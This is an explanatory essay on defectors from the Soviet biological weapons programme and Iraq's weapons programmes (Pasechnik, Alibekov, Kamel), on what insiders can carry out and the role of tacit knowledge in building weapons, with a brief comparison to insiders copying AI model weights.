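# Defectors from secret weapons programmes: what they carried, how governments handled it, and whether AI model weights could leave the same way

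## Closed states, secret weapons programmes and the people who leave them

Governments learn about other countries' secret weapons partly from people who worked on them and left. Between 1989 and 1995, three such people changed what Western governments and United Nations inspectors believed about two large programmes. Vladimir Pasechnik directed a research institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, was second in command of the organisation that owned the institute. General Hussein Kamel ran Iraq's military industry. Their cases are now also a comparison for the newer question of whether an insider could carry an advanced AI model out of a country that guards it.

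A closed state keeps its weapons work secret and restricts what its insiders may say and where they may travel. Secrecy alone is common. An American weapons designer also may not talk about his work, but he can ordinarily resign and go abroad with his family, which a Soviet designer could not do.

The Soviet biological programme shows how far such restrictions can go. Two KGB departments in each institute guarded the documents and controlled communications. Most people in and around an institute were told that it did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian, as cover. A smaller circle were told that the purpose was defence against foreign germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, some 30 people out of 4,200 had that clearance, though many others guessed. According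 to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibekov carried two versions of his internal passport, one showing his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee.

The journalist David Hoffman obtained internal Kremlin papers from 1990 and concluded from them, in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), that Soviet officials also lied about the programme to one another and to their own president, Mikhail Gorbachev. An insider from such a state may know his own part of a programme very well and the rest mostly by rumour, but a foreign government will want to ask him about all of it.

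A defector is an insider who leaves a state's service without permission and puts himself under another state's protection. Four other kinds of people can be mistaken for defectors.

An emigrant leaves openly, with permission or at least without anyone trying to stop him. Alibek told the US Congress in October 1999 that many former Soviet weapons scientists were living in America and Europe and that others had gone to Iran (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). Those who simply took a job abroad were emigrants, even if the job was alarming.

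A spy in place keeps his job while passing secrets out, so his foreign contacts can ask him to look something up. They lose that access when he defects. Sergei Tretyakov, the deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence in New York, for example, reportedly worked for the Americans from about 1997 before he defected in October 2000.

Leakers tell the public what they know, as Vil Mirzayanov did. He worked on new chemical weapons in a secret Moscow laboratory. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) describes how he realised that the military was continuing its work on Novichok, a nerve agent, with little regard for public safety and against Russia's international commitments. He stayed in Russia after going public, and the authorities prosecuted him.

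A thief matters because of what he takes. Once he has handed over a sample, a drawing or a file, the recipient can examine it without caring much who he was. A defector may also be a thief, and the argument about AI models concerns a defector who steals.

### The treaty and the organisation that broke it

The Soviet Union had promised to have no biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, the first two articles commit members never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep such weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States, and when it ratified in 1975 it claimed to possess nothing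 it would have to destroy.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never given anyone the right to check that its members comply. A British draft had included verification and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, noted in 2026 that people have often called the convention weak because it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but added that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared. Membership is no longer a problem, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 190 states parties after two more joined in 2025.

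Without inspectors, outsiders had to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted communications, published science and the occasional accident. In 1979, for example, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Western governments grew suspicious, but Soviet officials insisted on natural causes such as tainted meat. A well-placed defector is most valuable when suspicions like these exist, since they can last for years without being confirmed.

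The programme began in the late 1920s as a military one. From the mid-1970s, after signing the convention, the Soviet Union built a second, larger arm called Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Alibek testified that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's people and facilities, and that he had been responsible there for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He estimated that over 60,000 people took some part in the programme at its height. These figures come from Alibek alone, though he was in a position to know them.

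Biopreparat's military counterpart was the Fifteenth Directorate of the Soviet army, which ran institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Broadly, Biopreparat did research and development and maintained plants that could switch to making weapons if war approached, while the military took delivery and kept the stocks. Biopreparat's managers called the Ministry of Defence the Customer. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, stood above both organisations and set Biopreparat's projects in its five-year plans. The ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences also took part. The agriculture ministry's institutes, for instance, worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

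Both Soviet defectors came from Biopreparat. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad was one of its main research centres. Alibekov had run Biopreparat's production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan before he moved to the Moscow headquarters in 1987, and he became first deputy chief the next year. Although Alibekov was an army colonel and constantly met the Fifteenth Directorate's officers, neither man had made his career inside the purely military institutes, which were still closed to foreign visitors at the end of the 1990s.

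### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had international inspectors, but a defector still turned out to matter. After the Gulf War, the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, together with the related stocks, components, laboratories and factories. The resolution created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work. It gave the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear sites around the world, and told UNSCOM to assist. An Iraqi who knew about all of the programmes would therefore have information for both groups of inspectors.

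UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, described a three-step disarmament procedure in a report sent to the Security Council as an annex to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and the weapons would then be destroyed under supervision. The later steps depended on the first, and Iraq has acknowledged that in 1991 it decided to limit its disclosures to keep substantial weapons and capabilities. It also secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons. This was nearly as troublesome as hiding them, because inspectors who had not witnessed the destruction could not tell from the records whether a missing missile had been destroyed or hidden.

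UNSCOM could search sites, demand documents, ask other governments for intelligence and interview the people who had run the programmes. But those people would still be living in Iraq after the interview. Iraq repeatedly said that the papers UNSCOM asked for no longer existed or could not be found, but inspectors often found them. Butler's report divides the commission's history into the periods before and after Kamel left the country.

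### Three men and one definition

Pasechnik clearly counts as a defector. In late October 1989, while still the director of a secret Soviet institute, he visited France, went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Within hours, British officials had confirmed his identity and flown him to England. He had no permission to leave Soviet service, and he was under British protection from then on.

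It takes more argument to call Alibekov a defector, because he could also be described as an emigrant. He had already resigned before he left Russia. He left the army on 13 January 1992 and, in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, told the American television programme that he gave up his scientific and administrative posts in February. The Soviet Union, to which he had sworn his oath, no longer existed. He was a Kazakh in what was now a foreign country, and The Independent reported him as saying that he had wanted Kazakh citizenship and a chance to work for Kazakhstan. He spent most of 1992 in Moscow as a businessman representing a Kazakh bank.

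The way he left is evidence against that reading. Alibek and Handelman write that his superior, Yury Kalinin, refused his second resignation, saying the director of an institute was "not allowed to leave". Alibekov handed in his passes and walked out. His telephones began to click, and policemen noted when he came and went. A business contact reminded him that he was carrying a great deal of secret information in his head. In June officials at Kazakhstan's defence ministry offered him a general's rank to command a "medical-biological directorate". He took this to mean biological weapons and refused.

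A friend in the KGB then told him, as a joke, that he would never be allowed to travel abroad with his family. He could still travel alone, and when he visited New York that September, American officials sent word through an intermediary that he should stay and let them bring his wife and children out later. He went back to Moscow to fetch them. The family told the KGB they were going on holiday to Almaty, returned to Moscow as if the holiday were over, and caught a flight out of Russia the next morning.

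So he had left his job but had never been released from its secrecy obligations, and in a closed state that release is what matters. He also knew that his hosts expected him to tell them everything he could about the programme in return. He called it a defection himself, in the book and again before Congress, where he spoke of "my defection in 1992". The account of his exit is his own, and he has deliberately withheld details of who helped him, but its outline leaves little doubt that he was a defector like Pasechnik. Unlike Pasechnik, he had been out of the programme for about eight months when he arrived, so his direct knowledge of it stopped in early 1992.

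Kamel is a hard case to define for a different reason. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law as well as his minister, and when he fled to Jordan in August 1995 he hoped to return and replace Saddam. In the usual dictionary sense, a defector exchanges allegiance to one state for allegiance to another. Kamel did not do this, because he wanted to govern Iraq. But he counts as a defector by the test of conduct, because he left Iraq's service without permission and sheltered under the protection of Jordan's King Hussein.

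Defectors are better defined by what they do than by their loyalties. A receiving government is one that takes in, questions or protects a defector. It can observe that a man has crossed a border and asked for help, but not why he did so. Pasechnik, Alibekov and Kamel wanted quite different things from the governments that received them, and a definition that required a sincere change of heart would assume what those governments most needed to investigate.

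### Model weights

The AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the numbers little by little until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and such models are called open-weight; others guard them closely. The comparison with weapons defectors arises because weights are a file that anyone with sufficient access can copy, leaving the original in place. Pasechnik, by contrast, brought out what he knew, and the British had to question him to get it and then decide how much to believe. A recipient could test a working copy of a model to a degree that no defector's account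 allows, even if the person who delivered it lied about everything else. How far the comparison holds depends on the size of the file, who can reach it, and what else a recipient needs to use it.

The three departures, in order:

- **Late October 1989:** Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, goes to the British embassy in Paris and from there to England.
- **October 1992:** Kanatjan Alibekov, until that February first deputy chief of Biopreparat, reaches the United States from Moscow with his wife and children.
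- **August 1995:** Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, head of Iraq's military industry, leaves Iraq for Jordan.

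## What a person can take: an account, a skill, papers, samples or files

Someone who quits a secret weapons programme can leave with an account of it, a skill, papers, samples or computer files. Guards can stop some of these more easily than others, and some are much more useful to the people who receive them.

An account is whatever a defector can tell an interviewer from memory, such as where the institutes are, who runs them, what they make and how much. A skill is something he can do, so the recipient benefits only if he goes on doing it or teaches others. Papers include drawings, reports, laboratory notes and lists of suppliers. Samples are physical specimens, such as a culture of bacteria or a piece of enriched uranium. Files hold information in digital form. Most are just papers that take up less room, but if a file is a computer program, the recipient can run it as well as read it.

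| Cargo | Can a search stop it? | Can someone copy it? | Does it fade? | Does the recipient learn something, or build something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | No | Yes, by writing it down | Yes: he forgets, and the programme changes after he leaves | Learns |
| Skill | No, though a travel ban can | Only through long practice beside him | Yes, without practice | Builds, if he works or teaches |
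| Papers | Yes, if guards find them | Yes | No, but they go out of date | Learns; builds only with skilled people |
| Samples | Yes, if guards find them | Living cultures multiply; metals do not | Living ones can die or change | Learns what the programme makes; sometimes builds |
| Files | Sometimes, but a copy can also leave over a network | Yes, exactly and almost for free | No, but they go out of date | As with papers, except that a program also runs |

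A defector's account becomes a document when a debriefer writes it down, but it includes only the parts the debriefer thought to ask about. Samples vary more than anything else a defector can take. Enriched uranium stays unchanged in its container for years, while living organisms are much less stable. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar explained that organisms respond to humidity, the water and the way a particular person handles them.

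The value of what a defector brings depends on what the recipient lacks. A new nuclear programme mostly lacks the material. In a chapter of Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi report that the wartime workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. A state that received enough bomb-grade metal could skip all of that work. The organisms and equipment for germ weapons, by contrast, also have civilian uses and are fairly easy to get, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a new programme mainly lacks people who know how to work with them.

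### Knowledge that warns and knowledge that enables

An insider can warn a government that a secret weapons programme exists and report where its sites are, who works there, how large it is and what its leaders intend. An insider's knowledge can also enable a government to make the weapon.

One person may carry both an account and a skill. Alibekov had run a production plant and must have known a great deal about production. But in describing his debriefings, Alibek and Handelman stress that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's activities. A government can use such a picture to protest, ask for visits or prepare medical defences, even if it cannot make the weapons itself. A state that wants its own weapons would learn much less from it.

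It would still benefit from knowing that the thing can be done. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out one, partly from fear of the West and partly, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, because the Americans had shown that a bomb could be built. Britain's test in 1952 had a similar effect in France, where many people had thought that only a superpower could build one.

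A public warning can have the same effect on terrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, explaining that his organisation had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. A reviewer singled out the remark in a discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). A defector who tells newspapers how frightening his old programme was may therefore help terrorists a little, even if he reveals no technique. The help is limited because someone who believes a weapon is possible still has to make it.

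### Why skill is hard to carry

Much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon is tacit: people learn it by doing the work beside others and cannot fully write it down. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so can store, copy and pass on without meeting. Papers and files carry explicit knowledge. If making a weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, someone who steals a complete set of drawings still lacks much of what he needs to build it.

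MacKenzie and Spinardi, in a chapter first published as a journal article in 1995, asked whether the world could uninvent nuclear weapons. Skills decay when nobody practises them, even if documents survive in archives. The two reasoned that if every country stopped designing bombs for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted one afterwards would have to reinvent it.

Physicists understood the principle of the first atomic bomb well by early 1943, but building it took much more work than expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had guessed that the theoretical problems would need three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, its technical staff numbered around 3,000. Most of the extra work was practical engineering, and the laboratory ended up hiring biologists because they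 were good at handling tiny samples.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, and that newcomers acquire judgement by working for years with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. Many had a motive to say so, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Dennis estimates in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 designers at that level.

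The Soviet bomb is the best test of what papers can do on their own. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a fairly detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project. The Soviet team decided to copy the design because that seemed safer than using their own, and Stalin gave them enormous priority. They still took four years after receiving the material, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people at his new design centre and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The papers did spare them from pursuing as many approaches in parallel as the Americans had.

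More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, but they compiled a manual of the bomb from memory, with a good deal of help from Fuchs. They could list the components clearly, but between them they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and knowing what a finished part should be like was not enough to make it. In 1944 the planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The British had set out to copy the American bomb, but they changed the design twice during the five years the work took.

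Neither case fully isolates the effect of skill. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, which would have taken years whatever the designers knew, and other British departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that, for this reason, nobody can tell from the record how many months or years design alone took.

The American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, could draw on the national stock of bomb material and read Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. One left the tower that had held the device still standing. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem that documents and material are not enough, because Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos. The first test of every foreign programme also seems to have worked, which is evidence that documents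 and material may matter more than skill.

### The same argument about germ weapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American biological programmes, from technicians to managers. Vector, the Siberian virus institute, recruited its first scientists in the 1970s from nearby Novosibirsk. The recruits included leading virologists, and Vector's director was a famous smallpox expert. She said in an interview with Hear This Idea that the recruits still spent about five years learning weapons work, with specialists from another Soviet institute training them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. Experience with one organism also helps little with the next, so a programme that switches organisms after a failure more or less starts again.

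A visiting expert who answers questions for a few months will not pass on a skill that good virologists at Vector needed five years to learn. But Vector's trainers did eventually succeed, and an expert who moved abroad for good and taught every day might too. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel reached a similar view from a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan. She concluded that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment, because it also requires skills that lie in the accumulated experience of the people who did the work. If she is right, stolen papers are less dangerous than they seem, and the veterans are more dangerous.

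A single veteran, however, has only part of the knowledge behind a complex weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this knowledge as communal, because it is spread across a team. The Soviet authorities divided it further by limiting contact between institutes so that nobody would know too much. This reduced what any one defector could bring out, but it also gave the institutes great trouble turning laboratory results into large-scale production.

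Iraq's biological programme was much smaller, with about a hundred people. It started with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with party loyalists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that after twenty years the programme had bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent inside them. She blames management as much as missing skill, because superiors in Iraq, as in the Soviet Union, punished failure harshly, and frightened staff reported success whether or not they had achieved it. A defector from such a programme may therefore repeat in good faith results that his subordinates invented.

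Specialists can also underestimate how hard their own work is. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the stages one at a time, and at each he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, until he concluded that it was not so simple. American veterans responded the same way.

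### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi list some of the strongest objections to their own argument. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal contact with people who had done it before. The Soviet Union had promised China a prototype bomb but broke its promise. The Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When those designers left in 1960, they left behind some shredded papers that the Chinese could still read. China tested a bomb in 1964, about nine years after it started. Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered even less in the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it had.

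A rich and determined state does not need a defector, though one can save it time and mistakes. Dennis argues that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but probably does not stop. That seems right for large organisations, but the lack of tacit knowledge is a much greater obstacle for a small group with no engineers to spare.

Another objection is that machines can replace skills. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a piece of DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Iraq's nuclear programme is the best evidence against this objection. It began in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb by 1991, even though Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection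 of published science and a great deal of specialised Western equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also pushed the programme onto a harder route to bomb material.

Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer, partly by removing the need for skill. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) quotes an article that calls the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and replies that people have mistaken the field's ambitions for its results. An earlier article by the same three, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, compared the fear of "de-skilling" with what professional, student and amateur biologists actually do, and found the fear exaggerated. Eden, introducing the 2016 discussion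 of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, was less sure. CRISPR-Cas9, a method for editing DNA far more precisely than before, had appeared in print as the book neared completion, and Eden asked whether the book's claims would hold for tools of that kind. All this evidence is now a decade or more old, and people ask the same question about AI models. After PCR, it would be rash to count on any particular skill staying scarce. It is safer to expect that a long process will still need some skill, because a machine that does one step well leaves the others to people.

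Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the same discussion, objected that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. The Soviet military wanted weapons with predictable effects that would spare its own troops, and by that standard the programme struggled for years. But Hymans argued that the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Someone who only wanted to kill would not need to meet the army's requirements. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure to engineer new germs is weak evidence about whether a better-run programme could do so.

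Hymans's objection is the more serious of the two because it concerns what the evidence measures. The histories show convincingly that reliable military weapons are hard to make from papers, but they are much less informative about crude ones. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people with ordinary tools could build a crude nuclear bomb if they could get the material, and no known programme has seriously tried this.

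### A. Q. Khan

The best-known insider whose papers did help a country build something is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked in the Netherlands and took centrifuge designs and supplier contacts home in the mid-1970s. Centrifuges spin at high speed to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Khan was not a defector, since he left an open country for his own. Dennis, relying on news reports, traces Pakistan's knowledge of enrichment to Khan's work at URENCO, the European enrichment company.

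The supplier contacts may have been as useful to Pakistan as the drawings, because a customer who knows which firm makes a difficult part can buy it without learning to make it. Pakistan also got Khan himself, who had worked in the industry and could explain what the drawings left out. His case therefore does not show how far Pakistan would have got with the papers alone.

Khan still lacked a weapon design, since centrifuges produce only the material for a bomb. Dennis cites reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If the reports are right, Pakistan was still accepting bomb-grade uranium from abroad six or seven years after Khan came home, which suggests that it did not yet have an ample supply of its own.

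The design China gave Pakistan had reportedly already been exploded successfully in a test, but Pakistan still took several years to master it. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official as saying that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis judges that the gift made little difference to how fast Pakistan progressed.

Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and the country never assembled one. Pakistan had engineers who could learn from what Khan brought, and it kept them working on it for years.

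### The North Korean researcher in Finland

In July 2015 newspapers reported an apparent case of a defector leaving with files. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, citing a source in a human rights group, said that a 47-year-old North Korean researcher named Lee had fled to Finland on 6 June by way of the Philippines, taking 15 gigabytes of data on human experiments. Lee had reportedly worked at a microbiology centre near the Chinese border. One Free Korea's blog post *N. Korean biowar researcher defects, will testify about human experimentation* (2015) added that the storage device was probably a flash drive. Ware's *North Korean defector flees to Finland* (2015), in The Independent, reported that Lee planned to present his evidence to the European Parliament.

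Specialists repeated the story with some caution. 38 North's *Kim Jong Un Tours Pesticide Facility Capable of Producing Biological Weapons* (2015) mentions the defector and his 15 gigabytes in its first paragraph, with the word "reportedly", then analyses official photographs without relying on him. Lippert (2015), in *NORTH KOREA*, noted that nobody knew whether the man had defected. Some Finnish agencies said they knew nothing about him, and another would not discuss individual cases.

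The story was false. NK News, a news service that covers North Korea, reported that Lee Bong-suk, the Yonhap journalist who first reported the story, had admitted this to the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. He said a human rights organisation, which he did not name, had given him false information. The 15-gigabyte figure had made it sound as if somebody had examined the device. The case provides no evidence about what defectors carry.

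One example of a valuable weapons file is the software that American laboratories use to simulate nuclear explosions, which designers call codes. Dennis writes that the United States took the possible loss of such codes to a foreign power very seriously. A foreign laboratory with only the file could copy and run it, but would have to find out for itself when to trust the results. American designers had learned this from nuclear tests. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served to check the codes rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction.

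## Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989: an institute director confirms a suspicion

When Vladimir Pasechnik asked for asylum in October 1989, British intelligence analysts had believed for several years that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. They had little proof, and many academic scientists thought they were wrong. Pasechnik had directed one of the Soviet weapons programme's institutes for about fourteen years. He could tell the analysts what it did, who gave it orders and which other institutes it worked with.

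### The institute in Leningrad

Pasechnik gave his first interview to Urban (1993), whose article *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* appeared in the British weekly The Spectator. In 1975, when Pasechnik was a physicist in his late thirties, Biopreparat offered him an institute of his own in Leningrad. According to his New York Times obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), he had an unlimited budget for Western equipment and could recruit the best people available. He still spent about five years fighting officials for staff, equipment and buildings, and serious work began only in 1980. The institute eventually had a staff of 400.

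Biopreparat's head, General V. I. Ogarkov, ordered the institute to study how to make germ agents more effective as weapons. Because the institute stood in the middle of a large city, its staff worked with harmless vaccine strains. Other institutes handled the dangerous organisms, with plague and anthrax at Obolensk, outside Moscow, and viruses at Vector, in Koltsovo, Siberia. From 1983 to 1985 Pasechnik's staff studied tularaemia, a debilitating disease that people often catch from rabbits. Biopreparat's council then told them to work intensively on plague.

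He learned a lot about the network there. His strains came from Obolensk, and he worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents he received. He also knew what Biopreparat's council discussed, including the idea that special forces or terrorists might release plague in an undeclared war. He presumably knew less about the military institutes and how the army planned to use what Biopreparat developed.

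Pasechnik said he had taken the job without knowing its purpose. According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he thought the work was civilian until military biological warfare officers arrived at the institute. He carried on because he believed the Soviet Union had to keep pace with the Americans. When he stopped believing this, he tried to move his staff to medical research. The authorities would not let him test a new compound against cancer, and used it to make plague more potent instead. He told Urban that he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop the programme.

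Pasechnik said he learned only after defecting that a treaty banned his work. He had an obvious reason to say so, but it may be true. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996 and later inspected Soviet institutes, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that some people he met there had probably never heard of the treaty. Everything else about Pasechnik's motives also rests on his own word, and he kept running the institute for years after he understood its purpose.

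### The journey and the debriefing

Sources disagree about how he defected. Urban wrote that he did so on a business trip to Britain, while The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* says he was attending a scientific conference. In Saxon's account, he had been planning to defect since 1988 but had never had permission to travel abroad. In the summer of 1989 he volunteered to close a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment. He was supposed to sign the contracts in Toulouse, but he telephoned the British embassy in Paris. The Times also reported that he was in France on business, but said he evaded his KGB minder and went to the embassy in person.

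The Paris route is much more likely. Saxon and The Times agree on it, though they differ over the details, and a purchase from a French company explains why Moscow let an institute director travel. Urban's "business trip to Britain" may be a mistake, or Pasechnik's hosts may not have wanted him to discuss France in 1993.

Pasechnik seems to have brought nothing but his memory. Neither Davis nor Urban nor any of the obituaries mentions him bringing papers, samples or files. Davis describes months of talking, and the only documents he mentions are those that British officials wrote afterwards. It would be unsurprising if Pasechnik carried nothing out, since the KGB guarded his institute's records and sent a minder with him. He also left behind his wife, two sons and stepdaughter, who joined him in Britain later.

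The Times reported that the British questioned Pasechnik intensively for many months. According to The Irish Times, they were cautious about his information at first because the West knew little about him. Accounts differ on basic facts about his life. Urban wrote that his father died in the war with Finland, while The Irish Times reported that both his parents died in the fighting at Stalingrad.

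### What he added to what the British believed

By the mid-to-late 1980s, Davis told Frontline, he and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret offensive programme. They had worried about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and about events in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Their American counterparts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced an illustrated booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. But academic critics cast doubt on such claims, and Davis accepted that a government must be very sure before making such a serious accusation. The analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones", he said, but had little detail about the weapons.

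Shortly after Pasechnik arrived, Davis's superior handed him a message about what the defector was saying. Davis's heart sank when he read that the programme, or a large part of it, was strategic. Analysts had argued over whether Soviet germ weapons would be tactical, for use against troops in battle, or strategic. Davis defined a strategic weapon as one that can change the outcome of a whole war, and the term often refers to weapons that can strike the enemy's home territory. Plague and smallpox spread from person to person, so an attacker could infect some of the people in a city, who would then infect the rest.

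Pasechnik's doubts about the weapons fit this reading. He told Urban that he was sceptical about germ-filled shells, because plague takes time to develop and a battle might be over before anyone fell ill. But he expected plague bombs used on a city of 100,000 to kill about half the people and spread panic across the country. His scepticism also makes him more believable, because a defector who wanted to impress his hosts had little reason to tell them that some of the weapons would not work.

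Pasechnik could not supply a war plan. In *The Dead Hand*, a talk given at an American nuclear weapons laboratory more than twenty years later, Hoffman (2011) still listed the targets, the means of delivery and the military doctrine as unknown. Calling the programme strategic was an inference, probably a sound one, from the choice of organisms and the size of the effort. Nobody has reported that Pasechnik saw orders to attack cities.

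Pasechnik told Urban that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Alibekov, who confirmed the main points of Pasechnik's account after 1992 and was better placed to know, put the number of employees about 7,000 higher. Davis gave a figure of about 1.5 billion roubles for the expansion that began in the early 1970s, which equals 100 million a year for fifteen years. This is weak support for Pasechnik's budget figure, since Davis had debriefed him and may have got the number from him.

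Later writers sometimes stated Pasechnik's claims more firmly than he did. The Irish Times reported that by 1987 the Soviet Union could make 200 kilograms of "super plague" a week, but Pasechnik told Urban that attempts to develop antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left. These may have been different strains. When Frontline asked Davis whether a super plague existed, he said it was very difficult to tell.

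### Moscow prepares its denials

The British told the Americans extremely early, according to Davis, and papers based on the debriefing went to the top of the British government. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik defected. Hoffman writes that Bush did not mention the biological programme. The Berlin Wall had fallen less than a month before, and the two men had Germany's future to discuss. The debriefing had also barely begun, so Bush could not have argued the case in much detail.

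Soviet officials realised how much Pasechnik could reveal and began preparing for questions. The evidence comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a former rocket designer who worked on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1991 and kept more than 10,000 pages of internal documents. They fill 20 boxes at Stanford University, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. In July 1989, three months before the defection, Katayev took notes as Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, described biological weapons to senior officials as the poor man's atom bomb. He recorded a cost of $1 for biological weapons, compared with $800 for nuclear weapons and $2,000 for conventional ones.

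The papers Hoffman published begin with a memorandum of 19 December 1989 about Sverdlovsk. Senior officials had discussed the anthrax outbreak and decided to go on blaming natural causes, although whoever drafted it hinted that the military compound might be responsible. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry tried to be slightly more open. It sent 15 people a draft resolution that would have let Soviet diplomats tell the West that an investigation was under way and exchange some information with the Americans.

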